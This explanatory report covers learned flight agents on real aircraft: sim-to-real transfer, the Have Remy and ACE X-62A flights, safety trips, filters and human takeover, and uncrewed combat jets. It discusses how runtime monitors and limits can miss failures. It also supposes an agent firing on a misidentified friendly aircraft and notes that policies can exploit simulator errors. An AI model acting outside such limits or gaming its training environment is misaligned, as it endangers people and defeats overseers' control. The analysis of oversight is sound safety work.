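Randomization helps only if the real aircraft lies within the range. One parameter in the model determines thrust relative to weight, and its measured value was 14.3 for the 3-inch drone and 27.1 for the 5-inch. With 30 per cent randomization, the first drone's policy trained on values from 10.0 to 18.6 and the second's on 19.0 to 35.2. These ranges do not overlap, and when the researchers swapped the policies in simulation, almost every episode ended in a crash. They then trained a general policy on values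 from 10 to 30, with similarly wide ranges for the other parameters. It flew both real drones, passing 31 gates per flight on the 3-inch and 46 on the 5-inch, but it was slower than the best specialised policies.

Varying a simulator's parameters during training cannot add physics that its equations lack. For example, changing the speed limits and turn rates in Strand and colleagues' environment would never make its aircraft stall. Because training maximises average reward, a policy can also still fail on a combination of values that rarely comes up.

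### Have Remy

The US Air Force used the method on a full-sized aircraft in a project called Have Remy. Graduating students at its Test Pilot School worked through 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division, to train agents that manoeuvre an aircraft to avoid missiles. Lockheed Martin made the project public in February 2026, and Aerospace America later interviewed three participants.

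Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot, said Lockheed Martin developed "dozens of different agents". The agents trained in simplified missile scenarios with randomized conditions. The best advanced from low-fidelity to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulations. In the high-fidelity simulations, the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents then flew the X-62A on about six flights over Edwards Air Force Base in autumn 2025.

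The students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the aircraft. A crew of two took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario, and started the agent from the tablet. The agent then flew the jet in response to a simulated missile. The crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters.

First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who flew in the front seat, said the hope behind the randomized training was that real dynamics would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training". That means the real values of ξ should lie within the range the agents trained on. For the two quadcopters, the researchers could check this by comparing measured values with the training range. Aerospace America reports no such comparison for the X-62A, so its account doesn't show whether the aircraft's real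 values fell within the range.

The crews expected most of the manoeuvres, such as weaving, or rolling 180 degrees and pulling. Wang recalled one they did not expect, when an agent banked right and pushed to turn left, instead of banking left and pulling. The crew floated out of their seats in negative g while the aircraft made a wide outside turn that became a dive.

The push can turn the aircraft as hard as an ordinary turn, but it also makes the aircraft dive. Suppose the aircraft banks 60 degrees to the left and pulls with a lift of 2 g. The leftward part of the lift is 1.7 g and the upward part is 1 g, which cancels gravity, so the aircraft stays level as it turns. If it banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes with 2 g instead, the lift points towards its belly. The leftward part is still 1.7 g, but the other part now points down and adds to gravity, so the aircraft accelerates downward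 at 2 g.

Whether this was a failure depends on the standard. The agent had access to the command, and Aerospace America does not report that the push exceeded a safety parameter. A descending turn may also be a reasonable response to a missile. Pilots avoid pushing partly because people tolerate negative g poorly, which would not matter in an aircraft without a crew. If the designers did not want the manoeuvre, they could have penalized it or ended the episode, as Demir and colleagues did after their agent exposed the pilot to strong negative g.

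The push in flight would count as a failure of transfer only if the same agent had not pushed in the high-fidelity simulation of that scenario. It is unclear from the published account whether anyone had seen the push there.

An agent's odd movements can still reasonably be treated as a problem, even when it uses only permitted commands. A safety pilot has to decide within seconds whether such a movement is a tactic or a malfunction, and that is harder when the agent flies unlike any human pilot. The agent may also follow every rule when the rules themselves are wrong for an aircraft with two people in it.

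Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard of Lockheed Martin said that the aim was to find out whether the agents could move from simulation to flight, not to avoid every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. All three said that the agents had made the move successfully. The flights support this for the aircraft's dynamics, because the agents controlled a real jet through hard manoeuvres and mostly flew as expected. But all three had worked on the project, and they gave no figures for how far real flight paths differed from simulated ones or how often an agent exceeded the safety parameters. Because the missile was simulated, the flights could not test whether the agents would cope with a real missile or with the sensors needed to detect one.

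### What a simulated test can establish

If a policy crashes in a simulator that engineers trust, they have a good reason not to fly it. Simulation can also reproduce odd behaviour that isn't caused by the gap between simulation and reality. Van Hamersveld and colleagues saw their policy swing the rudder back and forth in simulation, and the real drone did the same. They used the simulator to test explanations but never found the cause. They thought the swinging might help the camera judge distance, but it continued with a perfect camera. It also did not seem to help find a lost target or slow the drone, and the success rate hardly changed when a conventional controller operated the rudder instead.

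A clean record in simulation says less about the aircraft. The probability of failure in flight can be written as

p(flight) = p(simulator) + δ

where δ is the error caused by the gap. More simulated episodes give a more precise value for p(simulator), by the same statistics as for any clean test record, but they leave δ exactly as uncertain as before. After 1,000 episodes, the simulated crash rate of the 3-inch quadcopter trained without randomization was known to be around 0.6 per cent. In reality it failed in every flight, so almost all of its risk was in δ.

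It is also a mistake to treat a test in the training simulator as an independent check. A program that scores perfectly because of an overflow will pass all 10,000 test cases if the overflow is still there. Testing in a second simulator can expose reliance on the first one's errors, which is one benefit of Have Remy's series of simulations. When van Hamersveld and colleagues corrected an error in their equations and retested the old policy, its success rate dropped somewhat because it had partly adapted to the error.

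However, the second simulator has to differ from the first in ways that could expose its errors. Two F-16 simulators that both rely on NASA's wind-tunnel data could produce matching results even where both model the aircraft incorrectly.

Only measurements of the real aircraft can show how large δ is. A large error shows up quickly, and one 12-second flight was enough to reveal it in each quadcopter policy trained without randomization. A few successful flights cannot rule out a rare failure, and they give little evidence about untested speeds, loads or weather.

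## Limits enforced on the aircraft in flight

A few successful flights cannot rule out a rare failure, so test crews rely on limits that apply to the aircraft whatever the agent commands. The best-documented limits are those on the X-62A, the modified F-16 flown by the Air Combat Evolution and Have Remy agents.

### How the X-62A disconnects an agent

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used this aircraft to test experimental flight controls for more than two decades, so its system of safety trips is older than its use for machine learning. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system dates from the late 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when upgrading the aircraft's computers in 2022.

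Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, explain that experiments must stay inside a smaller flight envelope than the F-16's own, which leaves room for a recovery. Software monitors more than 200 limits, such as those on angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed, roll rate, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disconnects the agent, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot on board, who can also disconnect the agent at any time.

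This is a latched switching filter with a person as the final backup. The trip has to act before the aircraft reaches the real limit, because disconnecting the agent takes time. If the monitored quantity can grow at a rate r and the disconnection takes τ seconds to have an effect, engineers have to set the trip at or below

x_trip = x_limit − r · τ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the structure can take 9 g, the load can build at 5 g per second, and τ is 0.2 seconds. The trip then has to act at 8 g. If the load could build at 10 g per second, the trip would have to act at 7 g. Limiting how fast the control surfaces move keeps r small, which also makes the load limit more dependable.

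A trip can be alarming for those on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot in Air Combat Evolution, told The Air Current that after one, "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

The limits that Hobbs and colleagues list as examples do not include height above the ground or distance to another aircraft. An aircraft 200 metres up and descending steadily at 150 metres per second could be within all of them. To prevent collisions with the ground or other aircraft, Air Combat Evolution had separate "knock-it-off" criteria, which are conditions for breaking off an engagement. According to Shield AI, two of these were a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

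The 10,000-foot altitude floor leaves time for a takeover even in a fast dive. By the simple dive formula, an aircraft that passed the floor at 275 metres per second, roughly the descent rate in the 2016 Arizona dive, would need about 965 metres to pull out. That leaves about seven and a half seconds for a takeover if the floor is measured from the ground, or about five if it is measured from sea level, because Edwards Air Force Base is about 2,300 feet above sea level.

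### What "low risk" covers

Gray said that every one of these flight tests had been "low risk", meaning a risk "no greater than just normally flying an F-16". In the same interview he called the agents "completely unproven robots". The two statements are compatible because the low-risk claim covers the whole arrangement, including the envelope, the trips and the safety pilot. It would not apply to the same agent flown without them.

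The claim is also relative, because Gray's definition allows the same risk as normal F-16 flight. It covers harm to people and the aircraft, not how well the agent fights. Few people were better placed to judge, but Gray worked on the programme he was assessing, and his claim is an expert's judgement rather than a measured accident rate.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights

The first agents flew in December 2022 and came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, including those of its own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and DARPA's fought simulated opponents at close range.

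Aerospace Testing International reports that artificial intelligence flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours, and at one point calls this a single flight. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* refers to a 17-hour period. The figure must be the total for all 12 flights, an average of about 85 minutes each.

In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron said that the team had no major issues but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in the live flights. He did not say how large the differences were.

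Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports Hefron as saying that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The designers chose to omit these rules, and the team added them before the live flights. Without them, an agent could have learned turns that no F-16 airframe could withstand, and those turns would have triggered safety trips on the X-62A.

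In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, since fighters in a close turning fight usually fly slower than sound.

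At that closing speed, the distance between the aircraft shrinks by 1,760 feet per second. Two aircraft on a collision course would have 1.1 seconds left at 2,000 feet and less than 0.6 seconds at the 1,000-foot limit. Even a pilot who reacts within a few tenths of a second would have little time to move out of the way. The separation limit can end an engagement after a pass that was too close, but it could hardly prevent a head-on collision. Preventing one depended on both aircraft following the agreed rules before they came near each other.

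Johns Hopkins APL built a software layer between the agents and the aircraft, the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, and put training rules and safety protocols into it. The laboratory describes monitoring those rules in the software before a later flight, but does not say whether the layer could block a command or only report a breach.

### What the published record leaves out

Kohler reports that safety pilots never had to use the disconnect switch during the dogfights. Hefron said the same of the flights that led up to them. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) cites a broader claim, made in a DARPA video, that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

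None of this shows how often the safety trips acted. A trip works without the pilot, so there could have been many trips even if the pilot never used the switch. DARPA, AFRL and the Test Pilot School did not give the number of trips or training-rule violations in their announcements. The statement in the DARPA video would rule out violations if its norms include the training rules, but Breaking Defense does not report which norms DARPA meant or how anyone checked them. Shield AI calls "near-zero safety violations" a top priority, but this is a goal and allows for a few violations.

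Officials withheld the results of the fights for national security reasons. Those reasons may justify keeping win rates secret, but they less obviously justify withholding a count of safety trips. Outsiders could use that count, along with flight hours and the cause of each trip, to tell whether an agent stayed well within its limits or repeatedly relied on the trips to keep it safe.

The number of flights is uncertain. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* gives the Defense Department's count of 21 between December 2022 and September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 21 flights before the dogfights began. The department's own count is the better evidence.

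Even 21 flights without any kind of failure would only put the failure rate below about 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also assumes that the same system flew each time, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. Although not all the changes were to the agents, the system that flew the last dogfight differed from the one that flew in December.

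### Learning between flights

Engineers appear to have kept the agents' policies fixed in flight and updated them on the ground. An official from AFRL's programme said the team could fly agents, update them with flight data and fly the new versions within hours. Shield AI says it refined its agents between sorties by using pilots' comments in training. Engineers loaded agents from laptops beside the aircraft and sometimes loaded them after take-off, and the crew could switch between several agents in one flight.

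The agents' parameters probably stayed fixed in flight, although no one involved says so outright. People collected data, retrained the agents and reloaded them, which would make little sense if the agents were already learning on board. The aircraft can carry controllers that change in flight. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes SAFE, an adaptive system that corrected the X-62A's flight controls in real time. Lockheed Martin does not present SAFE as reinforcement learning.

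If the agents were frozen, exploration stayed in the simulator and the first premise of the argument for bounded learning held. The drawback of changing the agents so quickly is that every new version starts with no flight record. The AFRL official said the safety trips made that pace possible. The crews could accept an agent that was a few hours old because their safety did not depend on its flight record.

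### Have Leash: looking for faults before the flight

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical flight test, called "Have Leash", of a system that had not been built. In the test, a neural network trained with PPO flies a wingman, either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, into formation with a piloted lead aircraft.

The wingman has three layers of protection. An optimization filter adjusts the network's commands to keep the aircraft clear of the lead and inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on the map. An envelope monitor switches control to the safety pilot if the aircraft exceeds a limit on, for example, angle of attack or speed. The safety pilot watches for any other problems.

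The method, systems theoretic process analysis, examines every signal between the parts, including the people. For each one, the analysts ask how it could cause harm by being sent when it should not be, not being sent when it should be, coming too early or late, or lasting too long or too short a time. They call each answer an *unsafe control action*, look for possible causes and write a requirement to prevent it. These are four of the results:

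| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a move that would break a separation, airspace or envelope limit | Its training ignored those limits | Train it with penalties for the limits, behind a filter, or both |
| The filter sends an unsafe speed command | The filter works in feet per second and the receiver expects knots | Use the units and format that the receiver expects |
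| The filter provides no safe command | The crew switched it off, then on again when the wingman was already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
| The safety pilot takes over too late | Distraction, or losing sight of the lead | End the test if distracted, or if the lead is out of sight for too long |

A fault in units can occur even when the network and the filter's mathematics are correct. A command of 500 feet per second is about 296 knots. If the receiver treats it as 500 knots, the aircraft accelerates towards a speed 69 per cent higher than the filter commanded. A proof that the filter's command is safe would not cover this, because the aircraft carries out a different command.

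The crew must be warned because the filter can keep the aircraft in a control-invariant set only if it starts there. Hobbs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to geofences, which the crew may have to add during the flight. The interface has to check that the aircraft is far enough from a new fence to avoid crossing it. An aircraft flying straight at a fence at 200 metres per second needs about 1.4 kilometres to avoid it with a level 3 g turn, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. If the crew drew the fence one kilometre ahead, no filter limited to that turn could keep the aircraft from crossing it.

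The layers can also interfere with each other. A safety trip disconnects both the network and the filter, so if the filter pulled so hard to avoid the lead aircraft that it caused a trip, collision avoidance would switch off mid-manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to stay within the envelope monitor's limits. The filter must then act sooner, because gentler turns take longer to move the aircraft aside. Moving 150 metres sideways takes about 2.3 seconds in a 6 g turn and 2.8 seconds in a 4 g turn, not counting the time to roll.

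Some rules are not enforced automatically. Within 500 feet of the lead, for example, the wingman should stay below it so that the safety pilot can see it. The wingman should also keep at least 50 feet from the path the lead flew in the previous 60 seconds, to avoid the jet wash. Hobbs and colleagues call these soft constraints, because passing through jet wash quickly may do no harm, while staying in it can cause a loss of control. The network learns them through training, and the safety pilot decides when a breach is serious enough to intervene.

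The analysis can only find faults that the analysts think of, and they describe the requirements as early work in progress. Its strength is finding faults in how components interact, even when each component would pass its own tests.

Researchers have since tested parts of the idea. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a filter meant to prevent collisions and geofence violations in a simulated X-62A flown by a controller trained with reinforcement learning. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a filter on the real X-62A in September 2024. The filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits.

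A human pilot supplied the commands in those flights. The filter does not depend on where a command comes from, so the result is relevant to learned agents. But an agent may issue patterns of commands that a pilot never would, and 14 planned test points are too few to measure a failure rate.

### HAVE HOLIDAYS, HAVE HEAT and VENOM

The Test Pilot School ran two more programmes on the X-62A in April 2026. One of them, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its user sets, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The team also installed an agent from an outside developer.

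Unlike safety trips, these limits can be chosen by the user for a mission. A commander could use them to keep an aircraft out of an area even if entering it posed no risk to the aircraft's structure. The user can also set them wrongly, by drawing a fence too close to the aircraft or leaving out an area that matters. Kohler describes the purpose of the rules but not the limits tested or the results, so it isn't known how well they stopped an agent that was about to break them.

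In HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the X-62A towards a T-38 jet using live data from an infrared sensor. This was an advance on tests with simulated targets because errors in the sensor data could now affect the agent. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so the success rate cannot be calculated from it. It also reports nothing about safety trips.

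VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) moves the agents from a one-of-a-kind test aircraft to modified F-16s from the ordinary fleet. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an agent had flown one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. James Valpiani, by then a DARPA programme manager, told Aerospace America that a pilot took off, gave control to the agent and took it back to land. The pilot changes between human and agent control with a switch, and the jet's core software is unchanged.

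Unlike a safety trip, the switch helps only if the pilot notices the problem. Keeping the core software should also leave the F-16's own flight control system between the agent and the control surfaces. DARPA does not say whether the VENOM aircraft also have automatic trips like the X-62A's, or whether Auto GCAS stays active while an agent is flying.

The planned tests start with dogfights and progress to four aircraft against four beyond visual range, with electronic warfare. The agents will also have to work from real sensor data instead of exact positions. These changes will make it harder for a safety pilot watching one of eight aircraft to tell a clever move from a mistake.

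Saab, like the US Air Force, is moving to ordinary fighters. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab flew its own agents on a Gripen E in beyond-visual-range scenarios. The report says safety was part of development from the outset but gives no details of the limits on the aircraft.

### When there is no safety pilot

Valpiani told Aerospace America that the VENOM agents are meant to move to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force plans to have 500 of these jets ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In the Have Leash analysis, the control selector switches to the safety pilot if the filter stops sending commands, the envelope monitor fails or the selector itself has a fault. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot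 on board, so it needs a different fallback in each of these cases.

People still supervise these jets, but from further away. In one flight of the YFQ-42A, an operator enabled the autonomy from a ground console and sent mission-level commands (Taylor, *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*). In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions and left its software to carry them out. By November several of the aircraft had flown in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics with Shield AI's software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). None of these reports describes how much of the software came from reinforcement learning.

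An operator who sends mission-level commands can call off an attack or order the aircraft home, but cannot catch a bad pull-up as a safety pilot can. At 250 metres per second, the aircraft travels half a kilometre during a two-second delay from the radio link and the operator's reaction, and an enemy may jam the link. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in December 2023 that people can supervise AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", DefenseScoop reported.

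An automatic backup therefore has to do the safety pilot's most urgent work. After a trip, conventional software could level the wings, climb to a safe height and circle or fly home. The X-62A already does something similar in the first moments after a trip, but it can then hand over to a pilot, which the backup could never do. Engineers would have to show that the backup can recover from every state in which a trip might occur, even if the aircraft is damaged or a sensor is faulty. When a sensor is faulty on the X-62A, a pilot can compare the instruments with the view outside.

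Having nobody on board also makes some problems easier. The aircraft can pull more g than a person could tolerate, so the backup may be able to recover more sharply, and a crash kills no one on board. But people on the ground are still at risk, as are the crews of nearby fighters, because the uncrewed jet flies close to them in formation.

### Who sets the limits and who approves them

The limits on a single flight include the aircraft's envelope and safety trips, which engineers set. Air Force training instructions add rules such as the minimum distance between fighters, and the test team adds criteria for each engagement. In Have Leash, the crew would enter the geofence, while staff on the ground choose the test points. The ground station and the pilot of either aircraft can stop the test.

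In the US Air Force, airworthiness authorities decide whether a modified aircraft is fit to fly within stated limits, and test-safety reviewers separately decide whether the risk of the planned test points is acceptable. Gray's "low risk" is a test-safety term. On an aircraft like the X-62A, both groups can base much of their decision on the envelope, the trips and the safety pilot, which stay the same when the agent changes. That would explain how a team could fly a new agent within hours, but it also means that permission to fly did not establish that the agent was safe.

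Valpiani said in April 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported. A test aircraft can fly without that certification because its pilots can take over. Software approval matters more for an uncrewed aircraft in regular service, and the certifying authority would have to trust either the agent or the automatic backup.

Hobbs and colleagues say that designers should set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms, but they give no values. A trip that acts earlier misses fewer dangers but ends more harmless manoeuvres. A false alarm on a test flight wastes a test point, while one in combat could disconnect an agent that is evading a missile.

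### Safe flight and correct decisions

Kendall said the X-62A team had shown that machine learning "could be safely used to fly dynamic combat maneuvers". The flights are good evidence for a limited form of this claim. Learned agents flew a full-sized fighter near another crewed aircraft, and neither DARPA nor the Air Force reported an accident. Before 2022, it was reasonable to doubt that a test organisation could arrange such flights.

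The limits protect the airframe but do not check whether a tactical decision is correct. If an agent mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy, turned towards it at 4 g and fired, its load, speed and angle of attack could all stay normal, so no trip would activate. The dogfights could not show the consequences of such a mistake, because the weapons were simulated and everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent.

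According to a Defense Department update reported by DefenseScoop, the team trained and tested agents for compliance with combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The department described this as work done "in advance of formal verification methods" and gave no figures for how often agents complied. Learned compliance is also a weaker safeguard than a limit the agent cannot break.

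Flying and tactics also can't be fully separated at close range, because a tactical fault can cause a collision. Pilots complained that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for gunshots. Shield AI does not report that a safety trip caught this behavior. The pilots noticed it, and engineers corrected it through training.

Limits on tactical decisions are possible, but measurements of g and angle aren't enough to enforce them, because whether a shot should be approved depends on who is in the other aircraft. The rule from the "rogue drone" example, which blocks every shot that a person hasn't approved, would stop the agent from firing at the friendly aircraft unless the person made the same mistake. Kendall's warning about delay applies most strongly to dogfights, where the advantage can change within seconds. At longer range there is often more time to ask for approval, and a person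 can approve a target before the fight begins.
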